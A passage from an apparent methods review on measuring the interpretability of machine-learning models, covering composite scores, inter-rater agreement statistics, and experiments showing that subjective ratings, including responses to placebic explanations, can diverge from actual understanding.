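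Atrey and colleagues plotted the scores of 26 models against accuracy and drew a best-fit line through each plot. They concluded that accuracy generally improves as interpretability falls, with many exceptions. The slope of such a line depends on the spacing of the scores, and therefore on all these choices. Some of their findings don't depend on the score. For example, on reviews of office products, BERT alone was right 55.8 percent of the time, and logistic regression with TF-IDF and BERT's prediction was right 59.0 percent.

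They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other tasks or datasets, that they tested only certain models, and that scoring any new model requires experts again. They hope to replace the expert ratings with analytical measures. They don't list the weights, the embedding scores or the dependence on the comparison set as limitations.

Margot and Luta (2020), in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms*, are more explicit about that dependence. Their score is a weighted sum of accuracy relative to a simple baseline, the stability of the rules across two samples of data, and simplicity. They calculate simplicity by dividing the total length of the shortest rule set in the comparison by the total length of the model's rule set. The analyst chooses the weights, and Margot and Luta say the score makes sense only within the set of algorithms compared.

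Even the order of two models can change with that set. Suppose accuracy and stability add up to 1.1 for model A and 1.4 for model B, and their rules have total lengths of 10 and 20. With equal weights, A scores higher than B, 2.1 to 1.9 (leaving out the common factor of one third). Adding a third model with a total length of 5 halves both simplicity terms, and B then scores higher than A, 1.65 to 1.60.

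### Where the weights and inputs come from

Ge, Yao and Du (2025), in *Medical Priority Fusion*, report an interpretability score of 80 percent for a system that screens blood tests from pregnant women for chromosomal abnormalities in the fetus. It mixes the outputs of naive Bayes and a decision tree, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The score has four components:

$$0.3(0.85)+0.25(0.78)+0.25(0.82)+0.2(0.75)=0.805$$

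The arithmetic is correct here. Ge and colleagues say the weights came from surveys of expert physicians, but they don't describe how they converted the answers into 0.3, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2.

The components measure quite different things. The 0.85 reflects how short and simple the tree's rules are. The 0.78 is higher when the model's probabilities are more confident, so a model that is always certain would score well even if nobody knew why it was certain. The 0.82 is supposed to be the correlation between the features the model relies on and known clinical risk factors, but the same passage gives that correlation as 0.89. Only the 0.75 comes from human ratings. Fifteen specialists rated the explanations 3.8 out of 5 on average, and the 0.75 seems to be that average divided by 5. If so, a specialist who gave every explanation the lowest possible rating would still contribute a score of 0.2.

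Ge and colleagues also scored other mixtures, and their scores raise a more serious doubt. The last column below shows the weighted average of the two parts.

| Weight of the decision tree | Printed interpretability | Weighted average of the parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive Bayes alone) | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 (the proposed system) | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 1 (decision tree alone) | 0.85 | 0.85 |

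The other two mixtures score close to the average of their parts, though a mixture need not. Only the proposed system scores far above it. According to the printed scores, raising the tree's weight from 0.2 to 0.5 makes the system less interpretable. Ge and colleagues don't explain why. The proposed system detects 89.3 percent of abnormal cases, the same share as naive Bayes alone, so its claimed advantage is the 15 extra points of interpretability. Those points also put it above the threshold for clinical use. Ge and colleagues set that threshold at 75 percent in one place and 70 percent in another, and a score of 0.69 would fall below both.

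A composite score can also be large even when it is based on very little information. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) ranks pretrained models for medical tables on six qualities. Interpretability has four parts: clarity of feature importance, transparency, consistency of explanations, and quality of explanations for single patients. The paper gives these parts weights of 5, 4, 5 and 5 for both iron deficiency screening and heart failure prediction.

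None of the four parts of the interpretability score was measured. Each part starts at 10 and loses a point for every relevant design property the model lacks, and the only property relevant to interpretability is whether the model has explainability tools. The only possible scores are therefore 190 out of 190 for a model with these tools and 171 for a model without them. Changing the weights of the four parts would still give 100 or 90 percent, so the column only records whether a model has explainability tools.

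Lotfian Delouee and colleagues write that a 10 means only that they found no design limitation, and they publish their rules so that a reader can trace every score. They also report that the inputs were unstable. When they checked each model against independent studies instead of its own paper, TabPFN v2 fell from first place in both rankings to twelfth and seventeenth of 45. It lost 48 points in the iron deficiency ranking, 19 of them because four papers had found that it has no built-in means of explanation. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues want future work to replace the property scores with measurements and to choose the weights more systematically. The measurements seem more urgent, at least for interpretability, because the weights currently have no effect within that column.

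### Summaries that keep to the order

The safest way to report ratings is to print all of them, or the number of raters who chose each point. Twenty 3s have the same mean as ten 1s and ten 5s, but they support different conclusions. The counts also let readers try assigning different numbers to the points.

The median is a reasonable one-number summary. In the film study by Xin and colleagues, the median rating was the second-highest of the five possible answers. With an even number of raters, the two middle ratings may differ. If they are 3 and 4, it is better to report "between 3 and 4" than 3.5, because Stevens's objection about unequal steps also applies to halfway points. But the median is coarse, and two architectures can easily have the same median even when most raters prefer one of them.

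Paired preferences can show such a difference. Each rater sees both architectures and says which is easier to understand, without having to judge how far apart they are. If 16 of 20 raters choose A, the result is unlikely to be due to chance, because a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1.2 percent of the time if there were no real preference. Existing ratings can be counted the same way if every rater scored both architectures. In the invented example at the start of this section, three of the four raters put A above B, regardless of the number assigned to the top point of the scale. The count doesn't measure how strong the preferences are.

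An ordinal model uses more of the information in the ratings and can give an uncertainty range for the difference between two architectures. It can also allow for some raters being more generous than others. Howcroft and Rieser (2021, *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data*) simulated human ratings of computer-written text and found that such models were better at detecting small differences between systems, especially when ratings varied a lot. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial for fitting ordinal models with free software.

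None of these methods works for a single rating by an architecture's author. Estimating how much ratings vary between people requires at least two raters, so we can't calculate an error for a lone 4 out of 5. Asking the same author again would show only whether the author is consistent. A table can still include the 4, but should label it as one author's opinion and exclude it from any average or weighted total.

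## Would other raters give the same score?

A second rater makes it possible to check the first one's scores. Suppose two people rate ten models for interpretability from 1 to 5.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rater B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The raters gave the same rating to only four of the ten models, but they never differed by more than one point. Whether that counts as good agreement depends on the statistic used to measure it.

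### The same ratings under different statistics

Percent agreement is the share of items that got identical ratings, here 40 percent. Some of those matches would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when two raters have rated the same items:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement. $P_e$ is the agreement to expect if each rater kept the same mix of ratings but handed them out at random. Rater A gave two 1s, three 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5, and rater B gave two 1s, three 2s, three 3s, two 4s and no 5s. So

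$$P_e = \frac{2\cdot 2+3\cdot 3+2\cdot 3+2\cdot 2+1\cdot 0}{100}=0.23, \qquad \kappa=\frac{0.40-0.23}{1-0.23}\approx 0.22$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

Kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. That makes sense for categories without an order, but it ignores most of what a rating scale records. Weighted kappa counts large differences more heavily than small ones:

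$$\kappa_w = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of items that A rated $i$ and B rated $j$, $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, and $w_{ij}$ is the penalty for the difference between $i$ and $j$. Quadratic weights use $(i-j)^2$. The six one-point differences give an average penalty of 0.6, while random pairing would give 2.7, so $\kappa_w = 1-0.6/2.7 \approx 0.78$. Linear weights, $|i-j|$, give 0.54. Both kinds of weight assume equal steps between the points on the scale.

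*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics, describes two more that suit larger groups of raters. Krippendorff's alpha is also 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two ratings. The intraclass correlation (ICC) treats the ratings as true measurements. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items rather than from differences between raters or random error.

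| Statistic | Result for the ten models | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 40% | As a first look, with no correction for chance |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.22 | Two raters, unordered categories |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.78 | Two raters, ordered ratings |
| Krippendorff's alpha, unordered | 0.25 | Any number of raters, gaps allowed |
| Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal | 0.79 | The same, with ordered ratings |
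| ICC, one rater, absolute agreement | 0.80 | Ratings treated as measurements |

The low values measure whether a second rater would give the same scores, and the high ones measure whether that rater would put the models in roughly the same place. If a paper reports only "agreement of 0.8", readers can't tell whether the ratings were very similar or the choice of statistic was favourable. The paper needs to name the statistic, the weights or distance, and the version. For example, the consistency version of the ICC ignores how strict each rater is, so it would be a perfect 1 even if B had always given exactly one point less than A.

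A reported "alpha" can also mislead, because it may measure consistency between questions rather than agreement between raters. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026), 167 people rated explanations of how an input would have to change for a model to give a different answer. The paper reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.88, which shows that answers to its five questions were correlated, but agreement between individual people was low.

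A paper should also give an interval, because ten models are very few. Here, the rough 95 percent intervals are −0.17 to 0.62 for the kappa of 0.22 and 0.36 to 0.94 for the consistency version of the ICC, which is 0.79. Both intervals are too wide to show whether agreement is mediocre or excellent.

### When nearly every model gets a 4

Suppose two raters score 20 models. Each gives one model a 3 and the rest a 4, but they give the 3 to different models. They agree on 18 of the 20, or 90 percent. Chance agreement is 90.5 percent, so kappa is about −0.05.

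*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* shows the effect with medical data. Two examiners made the same yes-or-no judgement about 60 eyes and agreed on 53, or 88 percent. In 52 of those cases they both said yes, and kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data to contain 27 shared yeses and 26 shared noes, kappa rose to 0.77, although the level of agreement was the same.

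Statisticians often call this a paradox, and some prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided ratings. For the 20 models it is about 0.9. But the low kappa is informative. The raters disagreed about the only two models that anyone singled out, so nothing here shows that they can tell a more interpretable model from a less interpretable one. A comparison that rates most architectures "High" has the same problem. The best remedy is to include some models that clearly differ in interpretability.

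### Why "substantial" means little

In 1977 the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed labels for kappa that are still widely used, including "fair" for 0.21 to 0.40 and "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80. By these labels, the agreement between raters A and B is fair when measured by plain kappa and substantial when measured by kappa with quadratic weights.

*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) treats 0.67 as the lowest Krippendorff's alpha that supports even tentative conclusions. Yet alpha and kappa are nearly equal when there are two raters, unordered categories and no missing ratings. In that case, a value of 0.65 would be called "substantial" agreement if reported as kappa but would fall below the 0.67 minimum if reported as alpha.

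Measured agreement also depends on the number of points on the scale. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), people rated the written reasons behind forecasts. Across 850 pairs of raters, kappa averaged 0.24 on the original five-point scale. It fell to 0.20 when the researchers merged the same ratings into three categories, and to 0.12 when they merged them into two.

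It is more useful to judge agreement between raters by how the ratings will be used. Raters can disagree a lot without undermining a comparison between architectures two points apart, but that much disagreement would undermine a claim based on a difference of 0.2.

### How well people agree in practice

Agreement about explanations is usually poor. Wardatzky and colleagues asked 216 people to rate explanations of film recommendations from 1 to 5 on six statements, such as "I am satisfied with the explanation." About 17 people rated each explanation. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.04 to 0.11 across five types of explanation.

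Most of the disagreement between raters in *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (2026) remained after the researchers adjusted for strictness, although a common defence of such figures is that generous and strict raters still agree on the order. Five annotators rated explanations for 30 claims. Alpha was 0.36 for how misleading the explanations were, and between 0.10 and 0.13 for informativeness, soundness and readability. After the researchers normalized the scores to allow for different uses of the scale, the three lower values rose to between 0.23 and 0.30.

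Studies that directly test whether people rank items in the same order don't give much more support. In the film study, the average rank correlation between pairs of participants was between 0.08 and 0.24, where 1 would mean identical orders. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people ranked explanations, and their agreement, measured by Kendall's W, ranged from 0.003 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. The researchers attributed these values to the complexity of the task and to individual differences.

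Raters can agree closely on a narrower task. For *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers independently judged descriptions of 40 features that sparse autoencoders had extracted from a language model's activity. For 92.5 percent of the features, they agreed on whether the description was plausible enough to pass (kappa 0.83). The sample deliberately included features with low, middling and high automated scores, which makes agreement easier. Both raters also had experience in the same research field. Rating a whole architecture with one number is a much vaguer task, so agreement is more likely to resemble that in the film study.

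Readers often can't check whether other raters would give the same score. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 recent papers in which people evaluated longer computer-written texts. Only 51 percent of the papers with more than one annotator reported how much the annotators agreed, and only 9 percent of all the papers reported statistical measures such as confidence. Papers most often used three annotators. Of the papers that described their annotators, 13 percent used their own authors.

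Reporting of rater agreement has probably improved. A review cited in *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) found agreement analysis in 18 percent of 135 papers, though the two reviews chose their papers differently. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. Reporting improved over those years, but papers that used people to evaluate models, as papers with interpretability ratings do, disclosed less than papers that used people to build datasets.

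### What averaging can repair

Low agreement between individuals doesn't make an average useless. If one rater's reliability is $r$, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of $k$ raters:

$$r_k=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With $r=0.4$, the average of six ratings has a reliability of $2.4/3=0.8$. In a single rating, 40 percent of the variation reflects real differences between items and 60 percent is error. Averaging six independent ratings cuts the error to a sixth, from 0.6 to 0.1, but leaves the 0.4 unchanged, so the reliable share becomes $0.4/(0.4+0.1)$. With three raters, reliability would be only 0.67. With 20, the number of experts in the composite score by Atrey and colleagues, it would be 0.93 if their individual reliability were also 0.4.

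Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that papers that average ratings should report the reliability of the average as well as that of single raters, because the single-rater figure alone understates how reliable the averaged data are. Each figure needs a clear label, because an author could report only the higher one, for the average, and let readers assume that any single person would give about the same rating.

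The formula assumes that raters make independent errors. If all six give an extra point to any architecture with a short formula, the average is also one point too high. The agreement statistics can even improve, because a shared preference looks like a real difference between the items. James warns that groups of similar experts are especially at risk of shared errors, and six members of the laboratory that designed an architecture are an obvious example.

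Raters in the film study probably shared a bias. A language model wrote the explanations. For one type, the researchers told it nothing about the user's tastes or how the recommender had chosen the film, so it invented any such details it included. This type got the highest average rating, 3.63. Explanations based on the recommender's actual path from user to film got the lowest, 3.12. They were also the shortest, and people tended to rate longer explanations higher. With more participants of the same kind, the researchers could measure this preference more precisely, but it would still affect the ratings.

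### Beginners and experts

Average ratings also depend on who takes part. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers plain-language questions about the parts of a neural network, such as which ones respond to dogs. It stores statistics about each part in a structured record called a Manifestation Unit, and a language model writes answers from these records. People at three levels of expertise rated the answers from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. Nine people rated answers about a network that classifies photographs, and nine rated answers about one that generates faces.

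| Ratings | Beginners | Intermediates | Experts | Beginners minus experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo classifier, all qualities | 4.40 | 4.00 | 3.75 | 0.65 |
| Photo classifier, trustworthiness | 4.43 | 3.87 | 3.60 | 0.83 |
| Face generator, all qualities | 4.17 | 4.11 | 3.76 | 0.41 |
| Face generator, correctness | 4.29 | 4.23 | 3.63 | 0.66 |

If one paper had recruited only the beginners and another only the experts, the same system would have scored 4.4 in the first and about 3.8 in the second. A reader comparing the papers would see an advantage that came entirely from recruitment. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only nine raters, an average of three per level, so one unusually harsh expert could account for much of the gap.

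Agreement between raters was extremely low. The ICC for a single rater averaged 0.07 for the face generator and 0.06 for the photo classifier, and Krippendorff's alpha was about zero for both. Chouman and colleagues argue that this reflects experts' stricter but consistent standards, not random disagreement. They note that two raters' scores were within one point of each other 76 to 78 percent of the time, which they consider strong practical agreement.

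That defence is weak. Suppose raters ignore the answers and pick scores at random, giving a 5 in 38 percent of cases, a 4 in 37 percent, a 3 in 17 percent, a 2 in 6 percent and a 1 in 2 percent. Their mean score would be 4.0, close to the real one. Two such raters would match 31 percent of the time and be within one point of each other 74 percent of the time. The real raters matched 32 percent of the time, hardly more often than the random ones.

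The gap between beginners and experts is also too small to explain the low ICC. If the three groups were equal in size and individual ratings had a standard deviation of about one point, differences between groups would make up about 7 percent of the variation in the photo classifier's ratings. Removing those differences would raise the ICC from 0.060 to about 0.065.

Chouman and colleagues say that raters agreed on which of the seven qualities were stronger, citing a Kendall's W of 0.26 for the face generator and 0.08 for the photo classifier. But nine random rankings would average a W of about 0.11, so the classifier's 0.08 shows no agreement beyond chance.

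Averaging over nine raters raised the ICC to between 0.35 and 0.38, about what the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. Reaching 0.8 would take roughly 60 raters. The answers may have been too similar in quality for anyone to tell apart. If so, the high averages could still be a fair record of general satisfaction, but they would be a poor basis for ranking the answers.

### When disagreement is information

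Some researchers object to treating disagreement between raters as a defect. James describes a growing view that it can reveal ambiguous tasks or real differences in perspective. *Evaluation of Text Generation* mentions the argument that the highest possible agreement may be the wrong goal for judgements about language.

Two raters can give different interpretability scores without either being wrong, because interpretability depends on who is trying to understand the model. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, distinguish between whether a user can follow a model, whether it fits what the user already knows, and whether it serves the user's purpose. In their example, a doctor might explain an infection by the patient's medical condition, while the patient might explain it by their own habits. Similarly, a network's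 wiring diagram may deserve a 4 from an engineer and a 1 from a patient, and the average of 2.5 would not describe how well either of them understands it.

An author who attributes inconsistent ratings to diverse perspectives needs evidence for that explanation. If audiences really differ, people within each audience should agree with each other more than with outsiders. The same person should also give similar ratings to the same items a few weeks later. If agreement is just as low among experts alone as in the whole group, differences in expertise don't explain the disagreement.

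Reporting scores by group lets readers check whether different kinds of raters agree. The researchers should choose the groups before they collect ratings and say how they decided who was an expert. For each group, the paper should give the number of people, how many chose each point on the scale, and how closely they agreed with each other. It should also give each group's difference in scores between the architectures, with an uncertainty interval, because two groups can use the scale differently and still prefer the same design.

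Beginners and experts can also prefer different architectures. Suppose beginners give architecture A an average of 4.4 and B 3.9, while experts give A 3.4 and B 3.9. B averages 3.9 under any mix of the two groups. A ties with B when the groups are equal in size, leads with 4.15 when there are three beginners for every expert, and trails with 3.65 when there are three experts for every beginner.

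## Does a higher rating mean that people understand the model better?

Close agreement between raters makes a score reliable, but not necessarily a valid measure of understanding. A valid score also has to meet three other requirements, and a rating can fail any of them.

- **Content validity** means that the rating covers every part of the concept. Suppose interpretability includes knowing when the model is likely to be wrong. Researchers can show raters two explanations that differ only in whether they reveal the model's weak spots. If both get a 4, the rating doesn't cover that part.
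- **Criterion validity** means that the rating goes together with performance on a task that needs understanding. Researchers can give one group a useful explanation and another group an empty one. If the first group does better on the task but both groups give the same ratings, the rating has failed.
- **Discriminant validity** means that the rating doesn't merely track something else, such as familiarity, simplicity or fluent wording. Researchers can polish the prose of an explanation, or describe the system in more impressive terms, without adding any information. A valid rating should stay where it was.

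Ratings of supposedly different qualities often rise and fall together. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people rated explanations in 30 scenarios for satisfaction, trust, completeness, understandability and several other qualities, and most of the average ratings were correlated. Explanations that are good in one respect may also be good in most others, or people may form one general impression and base every rating on it. Only an experiment that changes one quality at a time can separate these possibilities.

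A description alone can also change ratings. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, told some participants that an AI would adjust the difficulty of word puzzles to suit them, although nobody received any adjustment. In the first experiment, people who thought the system was responding to their errors rated their own performance higher than the control group did, both before and after the puzzles, but they didn't solve significantly more of them. Telling participants that the AI read their faces through a webcam had no clear effect on these ratings in that experiment but raised them in a second, again without a significant change in errors.

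### Explanations with nothing in them

The use of empty explanations as a test goes back to an experiment published in 1978 by the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues, in which a researcher asked 120 people at a library copying machine to let the researcher go first. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) summarize the results in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. When the researcher had only a few pages to copy, 60 percent agreed without being given a reason, and 94 percent agreed when given a real one, that the researcher was in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everybody at a copying machine, 93 percent agreed. The empty reason worked about as well as the real one only when the favour was small. Langer's team proposed that people examine the content of a reason only when something prompts them to.

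Eiband and colleagues tried the same thing with a mock-up of an app that recommends meals. Thirty people with a background in IT, split into three groups of ten, used it to plan a diet for an imaginary mother. One group saw no explanations. A second group saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The third group learned how the app supposedly used the details to calculate calories and nutrients. Everyone then answered questions on a five-point scale.

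| Statement | Median, no explanation | Median, placebic | Median, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| I feel I have understood how the algorithm processes the data | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| The explanations made the algorithm more understandable | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| The scope and content of the explanations were just right | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| I trust the algorithm and its recommendations | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The placebic explanations also affected what people did. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, four people in each group that received explanations accepted it, and nobody did in the group that received none. With ten people per group, these results are only suggestive, and people did rate the real explanations a point higher than the placebic ones on two of the eight questions about trust and understanding. But a researcher who compared only the first two columns would have concluded that the empty sentences made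 the algorithm understandable.

Eiband and colleagues didn't test whether anyone understood more, but two later studies from the University of Tulsa did. The first, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), taught chess tactics to online workers. Participants practised on up to ten puzzles while a computer assistant recommended moves, then tried up to five test puzzles without explanations. The placebic group read sentences such as "This move is the most advantageous." The third group read what the researchers call actionable explanations, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", which name a tactic that a learner can look for again.

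The score for a puzzle was

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{moves}\times\text{seconds}}}$$

so quick solutions with few mistakes scored highest. The average test score was 0.129 with useful explanations, 0.102 with placebic ones and 0.110 with none. For someone who made only the two correct moves, 0.129 corresponds to about 30 seconds and 0.102 to about 48. The difference between useful and placebic explanations was statistically significant (p = 0.024), but the difference between useful explanations and none was not. During practice the placebic group had actually scored highest, at 0.130, so its members lost a fifth of their score when the help disappeared.

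These scores come from 208 test attempts by 70 people. Shymanski and colleagues discarded another 163 attempts because they were unfinished, took more than five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes. This removed a lot of data, but they kept about 56 percent of the attempts in every group.

After the test, 96 people rated nine statements on a seven-point scale. The three groups didn't differ significantly in satisfaction with the practice or the assistant, or in how much they thought the explanations had helped. But with about 32 people per group, a study can reliably detect only differences of around 0.7 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a noticeable difference in ratings. Placebic explanations also weren't more satisfying than no explanations, although the researchers had predicted they would be.

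For the second study in *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) recruited 189 people, 63 per group, and chose a task that few of them knew. In ten practice scenarios and ten test scenarios, participants saw details of imaginary Americans and picked the age at which each should start claiming a Social Security pension to receive the most money. A placebic explanation said that filing at 70 produces the most benefits for this person. An actionable one said that this person has a long lifespan and should therefore file later to increase the monthly payments.

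| Result | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in practice (years) | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Average error in the test (years) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

The group given actionable explanations made significantly smaller errors in the test than the group given placebic ones (p = 0.0025), and earned higher bonuses for accuracy than either of the other groups. Placebic explanations were about as good as no explanation.

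This time the researchers tested for equivalence, which means checking whether the data rule out a difference larger than some margin. With a margin of half a point on the seven-point scale, satisfaction with the assistant was narrowly equivalent for placebic and actionable explanations (p = 0.048). The test did not establish equivalence for the other two ratings. One of these, the perceived power of the explanations, also showed no significant difference, although the actionable group's average was about 0.3 standard deviations higher.

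Two of the three statements about satisfaction with the assistant concerned enjoyment, such as "I enjoyed the AI agent." A person can enjoy a friendly assistant without learning from it, so it isn't surprising that this rating didn't detect the difference. The statements about explanatory power, such as "The agent's explanations helped me understand the scenarios better", are much closer to an interpretability rating. Shymanski and colleagues showed only that they could not confidently distinguish people given a useful explanation from people given an empty one by using 126 people's answers to these statements. An objective test clearly distinguished the same two groups.

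Other experiments suggest that people sometimes notice when an explanation's content is poor. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, by Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), explanations that made little sense to a human led participants to underestimate an image classifier's accuracy. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, people guessed whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer of them followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none, the opposite of what happened with the salad. Empty explanations don't reliably fool people, but a high rating alone isn't enough to show that an explanation has real content.

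### Feeling sure and getting it right

The placebic explanations came from researchers, but *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations from real image classifiers. It covered four methods with 950 online participants, 50 for each of 19 studies. GradCAM adds a heat-map to an existing network, while BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree are designed to be interpretable. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the image, ProtoPNet compares parts of the image with examples from its training data, and ProtoTree makes such comparisons along the branches of a decision tree.

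In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible predictions and chose the correct prediction, so guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. The photographs showed birds, and the researchers hid the names of the species so that participants had to use the explanations.

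| Method | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Right choice out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

The last column covers images that the model classified correctly. When the model's prediction was wrong, people picked the correct class only 26.4 percent of the time with GradCAM and 32.0 percent with BagNet.

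Participants rated their understanding of the method three times, on a scale where 3 means fair and 4 means good. The average was 3.7 after they read a description of the method, 3.8 after they did the task, and 3.5 after they learned how well they had done. Several people said they had expected a better result, and nobody said they had expected a worse one. The drop of 0.3 points is modest, but the explanations hadn't changed between the second and third ratings. The averages also combine all the methods and don't show whether people who rated themselves higher did better than others.

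ProtoTree shows how an author's rating could go wrong. A decision tree is a standard example of an interpretable design. Participants answered 86.5 percent of questions about a simple tree correctly, but they did little better than chance with ProtoTree's explanations. ProtoTree checks whether a part of the photograph resembles a stored example, and people's ratings of that resemblance had almost no correlation with the model's (0.06). Someone who scored the tree structure would reasonably give it a 5, but the structure doesn't explain why the model scores two patches as similar. Kim and colleagues had also simplified the task, because the full tree, with 511 decision points, overwhelmed people in pilot studies. Bird experts might have done better than these participants.

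Professional training doesn't remove the gap between confidence and performance. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave eleven data scientists a model that predicts whether a person has a high income, and one of two popular interpretability tools. One tool fits a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input. The other, SHAP, calculates how much each input contributed to the predictions of a more complex model. The researchers had altered the data and built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced a strange spike at that age.

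On average, each participant noticed 2.5 of the six problems, and only four of the eleven questioned the spike. Yet their average confidence that they understood the charts was 5.6 out of 7. One wrote about the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A person can read a chart correctly without suspecting the data behind it, so the 5.6 may accurately reflect how well participants read the charts, but it is a poor guide to whether someone will find what is wrong with a model.

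Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts in which the researchers had swapped the input names, so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These people were just as confident as the others that they understood the charts and that the explanations were reasonable. But they were less confident in the model itself, so they had noticed something. The survey also provides one of the better arguments for ratings. People who used the GAM tool read the charts more accurately than people who used SHAP and were also more confident that they understood them, so the higher rating did go to the tool that people understood better.

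### Better for one task and worse for another

Even a valid measure of performance on one task may not predict performance on another. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total for *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). They treat interpretability as a property that researchers can influence, for example by changing the number of inputs, and study through its effects, such as whether people catch mistakes.

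Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that adds up weighted inputs. Each participant used a version with either two or eight inputs, and saw either its weights and prediction or only the prediction. Everybody saw the same apartments, and the two versions nearly always gave the same rounded prediction, so the groups differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

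In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at predicting its output. A rater who gave this version a 5 would have been right in that respect. But these people didn't follow the model's advice more closely than people who saw the eight-input version as a black box, even though following it would have improved their estimates. They were on average 0.25 points more confident on a five-point scale that the model was right. A second experiment with 750 people found the same results for predicting the output and following the advice, but the difference in confidence was no longer significant.

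Visible weights also made some mistakes harder to catch. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointed out the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage essentially disappeared. Whether transparency did harm therefore depended on what else people had to attend to.

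The two-input model with visible weights should therefore get a high score for predictability and a lower one for error detection, at least without the note.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, found that people's preferences between two kinds of explanation can reverse when the task changes. They simulated an AI that predicted whether a meal's fat content was above some limit and was wrong a quarter of the time. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals with known fat content. The other listed the ingredients the AI had recognized.

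In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the other, 102 people made their own decisions about the meals, and 65 of them received both recommendations and explanations from the AI.

| Measure | Example meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct answers | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: trust (out of 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Predicting the AI: share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
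| Own decisions: trust (out of 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Own decisions: share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Own decisions: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Own decisions: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

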